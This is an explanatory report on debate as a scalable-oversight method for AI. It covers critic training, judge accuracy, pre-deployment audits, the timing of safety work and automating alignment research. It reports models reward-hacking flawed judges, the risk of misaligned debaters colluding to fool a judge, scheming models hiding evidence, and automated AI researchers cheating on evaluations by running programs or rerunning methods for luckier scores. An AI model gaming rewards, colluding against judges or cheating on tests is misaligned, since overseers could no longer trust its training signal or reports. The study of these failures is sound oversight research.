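### Whether the critic needs training at all

Much of this trouble would disappear if an ordinary model, told to look for mistakes, could serve as Bob without further training. The developer could then train Alice alone, as in plain RLAIF, and show the judge a critique before each vote. Debate would be cheaper and probably quicker to prepare.

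Arcadia Alignment, a research group studying scalable oversight, found some support for this in 2026. It simulated training by sampling many answers and favouring those that scored best, without changing the model. For each question, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker judge scored the results.

The simulation relies on a method called best-of-n. Imagine drawing n answers at random from a pool of N, with repeats allowed, and keeping the one with the highest score. The chance of keeping the answer ranked r, where the worst has rank 1 and the best has rank N, is

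(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 answers and n = 10, the best-scoring answer has an 18% chance of being selected, compared with 2% for a random draw. Raising n for the solutions simulates more training for Alice, and raising it for the critiques simulates more training for Bob. The researchers could therefore strengthen each player separately, which is difficult in a real training run.

The experiments used 28 questions from sets of programming tasks, formal proofs in Lean and visual puzzles. When the judge alone selected solutions, accuracy on the programming tasks fell even as the judge's approval rose. Adding a critic removed this effect. Adding a rebuttal helped further on programming and puzzles but hurt results on the Lean proofs, where letting the solver think longer worked better than debate.

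Selecting the most effective critiques made almost no difference to accuracy compared with using an ordinary critic. Arcadia Alignment calls the evidence inconclusive because the questions may have been too easy and selection among 50 samples may put too little pressure on the solver. The debaters also had no private reasoning, so the critic sometimes raised several false objections before finding a real mistake, and by then the judge had reason to distrust it.

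DeepMind's evidence suggests the opposite. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues used critics that did not learn alongside Alice, and the results were similar to or worse than those of plain RLAIF. They concluded that training the two together is essential, but they give few details of these runs, so this is not strong evidence either.

Both findings could be true. In the best-of-n simulation, the solver learns nothing from one question that it can use on the next. In a real training run, Alice might discover a trick that a fixed critic always misses and then use it on every question. DeepMind's other experiments suggest that such tricks transfer easily between problems. When the team trained on only a fifth of the problems, reward hacking developed faster, perhaps because a flaw in the judge can be exploited on any problem while mathematical skill is more specific. A fixed critic would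 also have flaws, and Alice would have thousands of chances to find them.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate without training helps only when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

Training also has limits. In a separate experiment, DeepMind froze Alice and used the true answers to train Bob. He learned reasonably well to classify her solutions as right or wrong. When the team instead rewarded him for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. Bob could recognise the truth, so the obstacle seems to have been getting the judge to accept it. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its votes too noisy to learn from. In either case, improving the judge might help more than training Bob for longer.

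### A partial use in mathematics

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has already used something like debate to train a model to write proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) first trained a verifier, a model that lists the faults in a proof and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. Mathematicians had scored a set of proofs, and the verifier's reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and theirs.

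A verifier could earn this reward in full while inventing the faults it reported. For example, if a proof deserved 0.5 because it omitted a step, the verifier could give it 0.5 but complain about an algebra mistake that wasn't there. The team therefore trained a meta-verifier, again starting from expert judgements, to check whether each complaint was real and justified the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so an invented fault could reduce the reward to zero. The average rating of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in its scores.

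The company then used the verifier's scores to train a model to write proofs. As the proofs improved, their faults became harder to spot, so the verifier needed new examples to learn from. The team had it examine each proof many times and used repeated meta-verification to check the faults it reported. If enough critiques were confirmed, the proof received the lowest score they supported, and if none were, it received a 1. The team sent unclear cases to experts or discarded them. In the last two rounds of training, this process fully replaced human scoring.

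Using a lot of computation per problem, the finished model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Training on critiques can therefore contribute to a very capable model, at least in mathematics.

DeepSeek's method is only partly debate because it rewards the verifier for agreeing with experts, not for defeating the proof writer. This gives the verifier no incentive to quibble, but it requires experts who can recognise a good proof, which a developer lacks on a hard-to-check task. Automatic scoring reduces the need for experts later, but the team still had to compare the scores with the experts' judgements to know that the scoring worked.

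Checking the critiques could still be useful in debate. DeepMind's Bob loses nothing by inventing a fault if the judge believes him. A separate model that checked his claims could discourage him from bluffing and perhaps allow him more than 150 words. Shao and colleagues found that confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one, which is encouraging. But Alice would have an incentive to fool the checker too, so a developer would have to test it under the pressure of training.

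### What a new model would inherit

Some early preparation has already become unnecessary. Anthropic published an update on its debate research in 2023, and a group at New York University took up the training problem the following year. The group had to train its models before they could debate. *NYU Debate Training Update* (samarnesen, 2024) describes how untrained models rambled, made vague arguments and opened with phrases such as "Good morning, judge". The group fine-tuned them on 969 debate transcripts, about a hundred of which were by people.

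*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* describes training Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to argue assigned sides of questions about stories that the judge could not read. The researchers first had to retrain the judge, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, because it agreed with a consultant arguing without an opponent 72% of the time, when it should have agreed half the time. Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points. Training consultants to persuade the judge produced no such improvement.

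Two years later, DeepMind could set up its debaters with prompts. If a company had spent heavily on debate transcripts in 2024, better models would soon have made those transcripts less important. The same may happen to some of today's work, which is a reason to be selective about what to build early.

The parts most likely to last are those that don't depend on a particular model, such as the software for training several players at once, the method of sampling turns, and collections of problems with hidden answers for detecting reward hacking. Knowledge of what fails should last too. When Kenton and colleagues asked the judge to choose between two solutions, Alice learned to exploit this method faster than she had exploited the ordinary one. Making her write short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy and didn't prevent the later decline. Another developer can avoid starting with those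 ideas, though a much better judge might make them worth trying again.

The developer could not reuse the trained debaters. Debate training is meant to shape a model's behaviour, so a new model has to go through its own debates. The developer would also need to rebalance the game for the new critic and judge. A 100-word limit suited one particular critic and a judge biased towards long answers. A stronger critic might do as much damage in 50 words, while a better judge might safely read 500. The learning rate and number of rounds may also need adjusting, and the problems have to be hard enough that the new model can still learn in both roles.

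Nobody has published an account of moving a working debate setup from one generation of models to the next, so how long this would take is unknown. Suppose, for illustration, that the software and test problems take a year to build and that each new model needs three months of adjustment. A company that had already done the first year's work would need three months instead of fifteen. But it would have to keep paying for some of those adjustments, because settings that nobody has tried on a recent model may no longer work.

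The adjustment would probably take longer on open-ended work than on mathematics. DeepMind's team plans to extend debate to open-ended tasks but has not yet published results. Until someone does, a company cannot tell whether moving to a new kind of task means changing a few settings or redesigning the debate game.

Debate gives an accurate signal only if both players are trying to win, which also affects when training should start. Kenton and colleagues warn that models that are already misaligned could cooperate to fool the judge, and that debate training therefore has to begin while they are not inclined to do so. A company that waited until it distrusted its model might have the software, problems and judge ready but have debaters that would not expose each other.

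## Preparing judges

A critic can find the flaw in an answer and still lose the debate because the judge doesn't check. In an example from Elasky and colleagues, a program printed 4 for an input of zero when it should have printed 1. The critic objected that the program failed on zero. The judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, wrote out a table of test results in which the program had a special rule for zero. The program had no such rule, but the judge approved it with 99% confidence.

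A stronger critic would not have fixed this, and Buhl and colleagues list good human input as a separate requirement. Preparing a judge means writing its instructions, giving it practice if it is a person, and measuring how often it errs on the kind of work it will judge. Most studies of judges use debaters that were not trained to debate, so they measure accuracy before any model has learned to exploit the judge.

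### Evidence the judge cannot see

Early results depended heavily on what the judge could see. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues had debaters argue about a text that the judges could not read, and found that judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy. In 2024, Khan, Hughes and colleagues found that debates between stronger language models also helped weaker judges in this setting.

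Debate has an advantage when evidence is hidden from the judge, because an honest debater can quote the decisive passage, which the judge has no other way to learn about. A lone consultant defending a false answer can leave that passage out. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that human judges in the 2023 consultancies made many of their errors because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

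Debate helps less when the judge can already see all the evidence. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested weaker AI judges on a range of tasks. When no evidence was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer directly. Many of these early experiments also made the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time, which made consultancy look worse than it would if the model could choose its own answer.

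Overseeing an AI researcher falls somewhere between the two settings. A company could open every log from a 12-hour run, but nobody would have time to read them all. A critic that pointed to the relevant entries might therefore help almost as much as one quoting from a hidden text. This is a plausible guess that a company would have to test.

### Five pairs of models

Elasky and colleagues studied the harder setting, in which the judge sees the whole problem and the proposed answer. A strong model proposes the answer, and a second copy, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. The judge, a weaker model, then decides whether the answer is correct. The consultancy version has no critic.

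The team used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model has to infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one. A program could check every answer, so the team knew when the judge was wrong.

Their measure of accuracy is macro-F1. Suppose a judge accepts *a* correct answers and *c* wrong ones, and rejects *b* wrong answers and *d* correct ones. Macro-F1 is the average of two scores, one for each kind of answer:

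2a / (2a + c + d) and 2b / (2b + c + d)

A judge that approved everything would get zero on the second score, however many of the answers happened to be correct.

The pairing of Gemini 3.1 Pro as debater with Gemini 3 Flash as judge shows how this works. The published error rates correspond to 75 correct answers and 45 wrong ones. After consultancy, the judge accepted 74 of the correct answers but also 22 of the wrong ones. Its F1 score was 0.87 for correct answers and 0.67 for wrong ones, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.77. After debate, it accepted all 75 correct answers and only 10 wrong ones, and its macro-F1 rose 14.0 points to 0.91.

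Debate helped in three of the five pairings. The table's solve rates are the shares of problems that the debater and the judge could each solve alone. The last two columns give the share of correct verdicts for which the judge did some of its own checking.

| Debater / judge | Task | Solve rates | Gain from debate (points of macro-F1) | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
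| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% / 65% | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% / 13% | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% / 29% | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% / 59% | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% / 52% | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The two small differences at the bottom could be due to chance. The team could have missed a real gain of three to five points in those comparisons, but not one of 14.

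Macro-F1 can differ between two judges who are both guessing, as a commenter objected on the team's post about the work, *When does debate help a weak judge?* If half the answers are correct, a judge that guesses at random scores 0.50 if it approves half of them and 0.40 if it approves 90%. But this doesn't explain these results, because the share of wrong verdicts also fell, from 19.5% to 12.1% for the larger Qwen pairing, from 19.2% to 8.3% for Gemini and from 30.3% to 19.3% for Opus.

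A harder objection to answer, also from the comments, is that the critic can agree with the proposer and both can win, which makes this closer to a second opinion than a contest. The team conceded that its form of debate is not adversarial. DeepMind's critic stopped confirming correct solutions once training rewarded it for winning, so a judge that does well with a cooperative critic may do worse with one trained to win.

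### What the critic and the judge each have to do

Elasky and colleagues explain the split between the pairings with two conditions.

The critic has to be better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones. The team compared the macro-F1 of the critic's own verdicts with that of a judge who saw only the proposed answer. The critic was clearly ahead in the three pairings where debate helped. It was slightly behind in the gpt-oss pairing and only 0.7 points ahead in the smaller Qwen pairing, so it could offer those judges almost no help. The debater was better at checking answers than at producing them in all five pairings, so this advantage, a common argument for using AI critics, does not predict when debate will help.

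The judge also has to check objections itself, rather than summarise them as if they were testimony. After consultancy, gpt-oss-20B had done its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts. With a critic present, this fell to 31%, seemingly because the judge deferred to the critic.

Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment cannot show whether failing just one would make debate useless. It also covered only five pairings. The checking rates come from a single AI reviewer, Claude Opus, and the team had not compared its ratings with a person's. Reviewer error probably doesn't explain a fall from 82% to 31%, but it might explain a difference of ten points.

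Where debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong answers. This helps in training because rewarding a wrong answer teaches a model bad reasoning, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward. The judges' macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's, so a company using this kind of debate should expect its judge to be about as accurate as its critic.

One of the team's examples shows how much can depend on the judge. The task was to write a program that takes two numbers, n and s, and builds a tree of n points, in which every point except the top one hangs from another. Each point has a count, which includes itself and everything below it, and the counts must add up to s. If no such tree exists, the program should print "No". The total is smallest when all the other points hang directly from the top one. The top point then has a count of n and the others have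 a count of 1 each, for a total of 2n − 1. The program should therefore print "No" for any s below 2n − 1, but the proposed program rejected small totals only if s was less than n. Given three points and a target of 3, it printed "Yes" and a tree whose counts added up to 5.

When the judge saw only the program, it worked through the sample inputs and one trivial case, then approved the program. After the debate, it tried three points with a target of 3 and rejected the program. Elasky and colleagues credit the critic with pointing out the true minimum. But in the full transcript, the critic declared the program correct. It had tested two points with a target of 2, which is also impossible, and wrongly concluded that the program passed. The judge noticed this mistake and found a failing input that neither debater had mentioned.

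Something similar happened in the team's main logic puzzle example, where the critic raised the decisive objection, then dropped it and endorsed the wrong answer. These two cases are good evidence that checking matters, but they don't show a judge learning the truth from a better-informed critic.

Rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether or not it saw anything after the critic's first message. A single critique may therefore be enough to check individual answers, though the DeepMind team found that a rebuttal helped in training when the judge was weak.

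### Stronger judges and wider gaps

Debate's advantage over consultancy can shrink when the judge improves. Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters, and gave it the same transcripts. Macro-F1 after debate barely changed, from 0.833 to 0.837, but after consultancy it rose from 0.692 to 0.805, so the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3.

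The judge's instructions mattered too. The original ones told it to distrust the proposer's defence and required a concrete failing input before it rejected a program. This seems to have encouraged the judge to invent bugs. In one case, both debaters correctly said that a program worked, and it passed all ten tests, but the judge rejected it for an indexing error that the line above had already ruled out.

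With simpler instructions, the smaller Qwen judge did much better after consultancy, and the gain from debate fell to 7.3 points. The same change made gpt-oss-20B worse in every format, partly because it began returning verdicts the software could not read. A developer that changes its judge therefore cannot assume the old instructions will still work.

At the other extreme, the supervised system may be much more capable than its judge. Engels, Baek and colleagues studied this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), using four games between an overseer and the system it supervises. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate had the highest success rate of the four games for a given gap in ability, but success rates fell in all four as the supervised system became stronger.

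The debate game gave a more hopeful result. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to lead people into common errors, the judge performed better as its general ability increased, while the debaters' performance stayed constant. Two evenly matched debaters may largely cancel each other out. If so, improving the judge would be worthwhile even if it remained much less capable than the debaters. But this experiment assumed that both debaters would argue in earnest.

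Debate therefore seems most useful for judges in a middle range, which are weak enough to miss errors on their own but strong enough to check an objection. How well a judge solves problems is a poor guide to whether it falls in that range. Gemini 3 Flash solved only about one in eight of its puzzles but used the critic well, while Qwen3-4B solved half of its programming problems but did not use the critic well. The tasks differed, so the comparison is imperfect, but it is a reason to test judging ability directly.

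### People as judges

The human judges in the 2023 experiment had no strong opinions about the questions, but real supervisors often will. Rahman and colleagues (2025) studied debates about contested factual claims and grouped human and AI judges by whether they began with mainstream or sceptical beliefs.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the study with two copies of Claude as debaters, used a similar design with 507 people recruited online. About half began with a false general belief about their topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each person judged only one debate, so earlier debates could not influence later verdicts.

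Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, or from 38 to 53 correct verdicts among 92 people. The improvement is statistically significant, but with so few people, the margin of error on the final figure is about ten percentage points either way, so these judges may have been no better than chance even after reading the debate. Consultancy did not improve accuracy, which was 51.3% before and 48.8% after.

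Combining verdicts worked better. When the researchers took a majority vote within groups of judges, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the final figure to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other didn't help; accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

Confidence alone also helped predict whether a verdict was right. Verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but made up only 28% of the total. A company could act on those verdicts and send the rest to an expert, although one error in four would be far too many for most purposes.

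When the AI judges had no assigned beliefs, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Google's small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, roughly the level of guessing.

The study is weaker evidence against AI judges than its title implies. Most of the larger models were more accurate before reading anything than the people were after a debate, presumably because they already knew about the topics. That left little room for debate to improve their accuracy. The researchers also tried to give AI judges false beliefs by describing them in the instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 then did slightly worse after debate, but a model that keeps giving the wrong answer in this situation may just be following its instructions.

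Groups of AI judges were useful mainly when they were diverse. Discussion among seven judges from five models raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. With seven copies of one model, accuracy went from 50.9% to 48.1%, a change that could be due to chance. Copies probably share blind spots, so adding more of them is unlikely to make a judge much safer.

Human judges can share blind spots too. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors, and they reanalysed earlier work in which a simple oversight method had seemed to help. Anyone measuring judges therefore needs to know what the judges believed beforehand.

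A developer would also have to measure its judges again if it changed the rules of debate. Most of these experiments used free-form debate, and Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) examine the limits of that format in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*. A judge in free-form debate decides who made the better case overall, whereas a judge in prover-estimator debate assesses one small claim at the end of a long chain.

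### An audit before deployment

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, recommend an audit before anyone uses debate on a new kind of task:

1. Collect a sample of the work that debate will cover, with reliable labels for which answers are correct.
2. Compare the critic's verdicts on these answers with those of the judge working alone.
3. Run some short debates and read the transcripts to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims.
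4. Use debate only if the critic is more accurate than the judge and the judge does check.

The team suggests a small sample, but the audit may need a larger one. With almost a thousand programming problems, the team could reliably detect gains of about 3.3 to 4.6 points. Precision improves only with the square root of the sample size, so an audit of 100 answers could easily miss a gain of ten points. Detecting a gain of five points would take roughly 400 to 800 answers.

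Labels are easy to get for programming, where tests provide them, but labeling an AI researcher's reports would take far more expert time. If an expert needs a week to establish whether one report is sound, 400 reports would take eight experts about a year. Planting errors in sound reports would be faster, but planted errors may be easier to find than the ones a capable model makes by accident or hides on purpose.

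Labels can also be wrong. In earlier experiments with BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, debate appeared to make the judge much worse. With debate, the judge accepted 90% of the programs labelled wrong, compared with 30% when it saw only the answer. The team traced this to faulty tests and unclear instructions. One task asked for a series of dates from a range that included both the first and last day. For 1 to 10 January, that is ten dates, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote sensible programs and the judge approved them, but the programs failed the test, so the judge was marked wrong too.

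An automated review flagged problems in 57% of the tasks, and the team revised 768 of them. Debate is particularly sensitive to such problems because a critic can win by pointing to a faulty test.

Mathematics problems with known final answers have a different weakness. Elasky and colleagues found that models often reached the right answer through steps that made no sense, even on recent olympiad problems the models were unlikely to have memorised. A judge that rejected the bad reasoning would be marked wrong. The team plans to use mathematics graded with rubrics instead, so that the labels cover the reasoning too.

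### How long the preparation lasts

Much of this work can start before a deployment exists. A developer can write the audit software, correct existing test sets and learn which instructions tend to backfire. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* offers a common framework for comparing debate with other oversight methods. For *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, the experimenter wrote descriptions of fictional subjects and controlled how much the judge knew about them. Invented material can prevent a judge from relying on facts it already knows.

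Human judges can also start training early. Michael and colleagues concluded from their judges' errors that better training, and perhaps a better interface or AI assistance, could make debate more accurate. Practice at questioning claims or asking for sources should remain useful with new models. A judge's subject knowledge applies to fewer tasks, so to prepare judges in advance, a company would need some idea of the work it planned to delegate.

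Other preparation has to wait for the task. *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025), which tested debate on questions about images, points out that each new kind of task needs its own guidelines, and that guidelines for acting in a complex environment would differ from those for describing a picture. A developer also can't measure how often its judge will be wrong about a particular model's work until that model exists.

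It is hard to say how long a judge's test results stay valid. New debaters won't necessarily make the judge less accurate, since the 2024 study by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found some evidence that judges do better as debaters become more capable. But replacing one judge with a larger model from the same family removed about three quarters of debate's advantage, and a change of instructions helped one family of models but hurt another. A company should therefore assume an audit covers only the models tested, and repeat it whenever the debaters, judge or instructions change.

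Repeating the audit doesn't have to take long if the labels are ready. Elasky and colleagues estimate that running full debates on 119 puzzles with the Opus models cost $184, not counting the original answers, and took about 25 minutes per puzzle. Many puzzles can run at once, so a developer could finish the debates in a day and spend most of its time reading transcripts.

How soon the labels are ready for a new model depends on the task. The solution to a programming puzzle stays correct, so a program can mark a new model's answers immediately, and a company that prepared early might need only a few weeks to approve a judge. An expert's verdict on a research report applies only to that report. A new model will write different reports with different mistakes, so experts will have to assess a fresh sample. Preparing early would still save the time needed to train people and build the software,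 but the company could face months of expert labelling for each new generation of models.

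## Could the work wait until a need appears?

The formula for the value of an early start implies that a company loses nothing by waiting if the warning time is at least as long as the lead time. Nobody knows either number, and AI progress may be shortening both. Faster progress leaves less time between a warning and the harm, but AI systems that do research might also finish developing debate protocols sooner. If a three-year lead time and a one-year warning time both fell by half, a company that waited would be one year late instead of two. Waiting would become safe only if the lead time shrank much faster than the warning time.

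### Work that more people cannot speed up

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord asked when people should do work meant to prevent a distant catastrophe. His main reason for delay was what he called nearsightedness, which means that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to tell which work will help. Someone who starts early may pick the wrong danger or the wrong remedy, or do slowly what later tools would make easy. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

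He also gave reasons to start early. Changing direction, training people and attracting others to the work all bring benefits for longer if they happen sooner. Some work also has what he called serial depth, meaning that each stage has to wait for the one before, like the storeys of a skyscraper. He was less certain of this reason than of the others, and the business examples he knew of suggested that it called for a head start of a couple of years at most.

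Ord expected most of the risk from AI to lie 25 to 35 years away, so needing a couple of years of serial work was no reason to hurry. If superintelligence is two to three years away, as in Irving's most likely case, that work could take all the remaining time. Nearsightedness is also a smaller problem over such a short period, but it still matters, since better models made the debate transcripts less important within two years.

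A rough formula separates the two kinds of work:

L = s + p / k

The total time is s + p/k, where s is the time taken by steps that must be done in order, p is the time one team would need for everything else, and k is how many times faster that other work goes with more people or computing power. If s is one year and p is two years, a company that speeds up the other work fourfold finishes in a year and a half. If it speeds up that work a hundredfold, it still needs slightly more than a year.

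Labelling answers, correcting test sets and trying different word limits for the critic can all be split among people working in parallel. Training debaters has to be done more in sequence, as did much of the theory. A team has to run the game, see how the debaters exploit the rules, change the rules and run it again. It also has to train debaters before it can test a judge against them. Nobody knows how many rounds remain, so s could be a few months or several years.

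Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, replied to Ord that uncertainty about the deadline is a reason to do more of the direct work early, because only the people working now can help if the danger comes soon, whereas many people will have had time to work on it if it comes late.

He put this into a simple model. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, he assumed, the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the work done, so an extra unit of work is worth a tenth as much if the problem will receive ten times as much work in total. He compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving 20 to 70 years away. The value of working on the early case, relative to the late one, is the product of three ratios:

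- how likely the early case is compared with the late one
- how well aimed today's work is at the early case compared with the late one
- how much total work the late case will receive compared with the early one

Cotton-Barratt asked a few colleagues to estimate three ratios comparing the early case with the late one. The median for relative likelihood was 0.22, and the other two medians were 1.5 and 10. Their product is 3.3, so work on the early case came out about three times as valuable even though that case was less than a quarter as likely. A second model, in which early work attracts more work later, gave 0.66, which makes work on the late case more valuable. The inputs were guesses by at most eight people, and estimates of the third ratio ran from 1.4 to 30, so these results are weak evidence for prioritising either case.

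A company that might need debate protocols in either two years or ten should give the two-year case more weight than its probability alone suggests, because in the ten-year case other people will probably do much of the work. This doesn't apply if two years is too short for the work to make any difference.

### Whether visible failures would come in time

A company that waits is relying on itself to notice when it needs debate. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, told a researcher who was less convinced that debate prevents catastrophes that it aims to produce a reward signal an AI cannot hack. He hoped this would make reward hacking less likely, and probably also scheming, in which an AI hides its real aims from the people supervising it.

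The critic thought an AI that exploited a flawed reward was unlikely to cause a catastrophe without warning, because earlier, weaker systems would have done the same with bad but not catastrophic results, and developers would have noticed. On this view, the main problem with poor rewards is that they make AI less useful. The critic accepted that they also make deeper misalignment more likely, but doubted the effect was overwhelming.

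Shah largely agreed about exploitation. He disagreed about scheming, where he was quite unsure how much bad rewards matter and thought the effect could be large. But he didn't expect scheming to come as a surprise either.

Neither of them expects disaster to arrive without any sign, but a company that waits also needs the sign to come early enough to finish developing debate. Scheming makes this harder because a scheming model has a motive to hide the evidence. Kenton and colleagues also warn that debate training has to begin while models are still disinclined to cooperate against the judge. If bad rewards do cause scheming, the damage happens during training, and the first clear sign might appear only afterwards.

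Anthropic's experience in 2026 gives some support to both sides. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, the company reported that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". As the critic would predict, the failures were visible and fell short of catastrophe, but the company's tests were supposed to reveal them earlier. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause. It has since added tests aimed at this behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no legitimate solution.

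Adding a test is much quicker than developing a new way to train models. Those incidents also weren't a sign that Anthropic needed debate, because better monitoring or stricter isolation might have prevented them. A more relevant sign would be expert reviewers missing most of the errors planted in AI-written research, or a model's reward continuing to rise while its accuracy falls. DeepMind has already seen the latter in mathematics, though people could reasonably disagree about whether that is the warning or mathematics is a special case. A company that intends to wait should decide in advance what it would count as a warning, because otherwise it may explain each one away.

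Forecasts give a rough idea of how much warning there might be. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites median forecasts of 9 to 18 months for what he calls the takeoff period, which runs from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top experts. If the warning came at the start of that period and the harm at the end, 18 months would be enough for the spot checks that an earlier example assumed would take a year, but not for a training reward that takes two years or a safety case that takes four. Nine months would be too short for any of the three.

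These are forecasts about something that has never happened, and a slower takeoff would make waiting safer. A company could also try to lengthen the warning time by slowing down. But in Gan's model, halving the computing power spent on making AI more capable extends an 18-month takeoff by only about four months, because progress in the model depends on the square root of that computing power and the total supply keeps growing. A complete pause would gain more time, but only until a rival caught up.

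### Leaving the work to AI researchers

The most serious reason to wait is that AI systems might soon do this research much faster and more cheaply than people can. If they could finish developing debate protocols in two months, a year's warning of the need would be more than enough, and most of the work people do now would be wasted.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) tested this on a problem close to debate. The task was to train a strong model using only feedback from a much weaker one, which stands in for people supervising an AI more capable than they are. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and a score of 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers spent seven days improving existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, sharing their findings and code, then reached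 0.97 in five days. Their combined 800 hours of work cost about $18,000.

The best method also worked on new tasks, scoring 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The second best scored 0.75 in mathematics but made the coding results worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. This may be because the company tested only one idea and used a simple scoring method. The AI researchers may also have found tricks that suited two particular small models.

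They also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and told the strong model to choose that answer and ignore its teacher. Another was supposed to predict whether programs worked, but ran them to get the answer. Anthropic caught and disqualified these attempts.

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reported a broader test with ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. For each one, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy repeatedly read the existing research, proposed a training method, wrote it up and tried it on a small open model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the result on three to five public benchmarks. The score for each benchmark was

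(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

and the overall score was the geometric mean, which drops to zero if a method fails to improve even one benchmark. The program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The AI researchers made progress on all ten problems. Their best methods beat the untrained model on unseen benchmarks, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that for deception, they closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while the best human idea closed 20%. The human ideas came from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each. An AI researcher cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human.

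The comparison with people is unfair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers could not revise their submitted ideas after seeing results, whereas the AI result was the best of about 150 attempts. The check on general abilities also had so few test questions that it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method in the hope of a luckier score.

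Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, to behave better. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the model's score on a behavioural audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version, which had been through Anthropic's full training. If each generation of AI can do most of the work of aligning the next, the lead time for many safety methods could soon be days.

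Debate is a poor candidate for this treatment in one respect, because it is a method of scalable oversight, which Chen and colleagues name as an example of a task where success is difficult to measure. They chose their ten problems because public benchmarks can measure success on them. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), another version of the paper, also warns that the results may not extend to open-ended research. Chen and colleagues expect progress to slow when failures appear only in tasks that last for days, because each experiment would also take days. In the formula above, more AI researchers raise k, but a long training run adds to s.

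Some parts of debate research are easy to measure. AI models could try hundreds of word limits, scoring rules and judge instructions on mathematics problems with hidden answers, and use a program to measure which produced the most accurate solver. They could also prove theorems about new protocols and check the proofs in Lean. A company has little reason to pay people to do this tuning by hand in 2026 if a later model could do it in a week. But no benchmark can test whether rules that work for mathematics also work for a research report that nobody can grade.

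### Who would check the AI researchers

If an AI does research on debate, somebody has to check that research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this problem by dividing research according to how people evaluate it. In some fields, people can check whether a number went up. In ordinary science, they judge whether an experiment was sound and whether its results fit the other evidence, and they have a fairly good record of doing so. In what he called conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they can only think about whether an argument is right, and their record is much worse.

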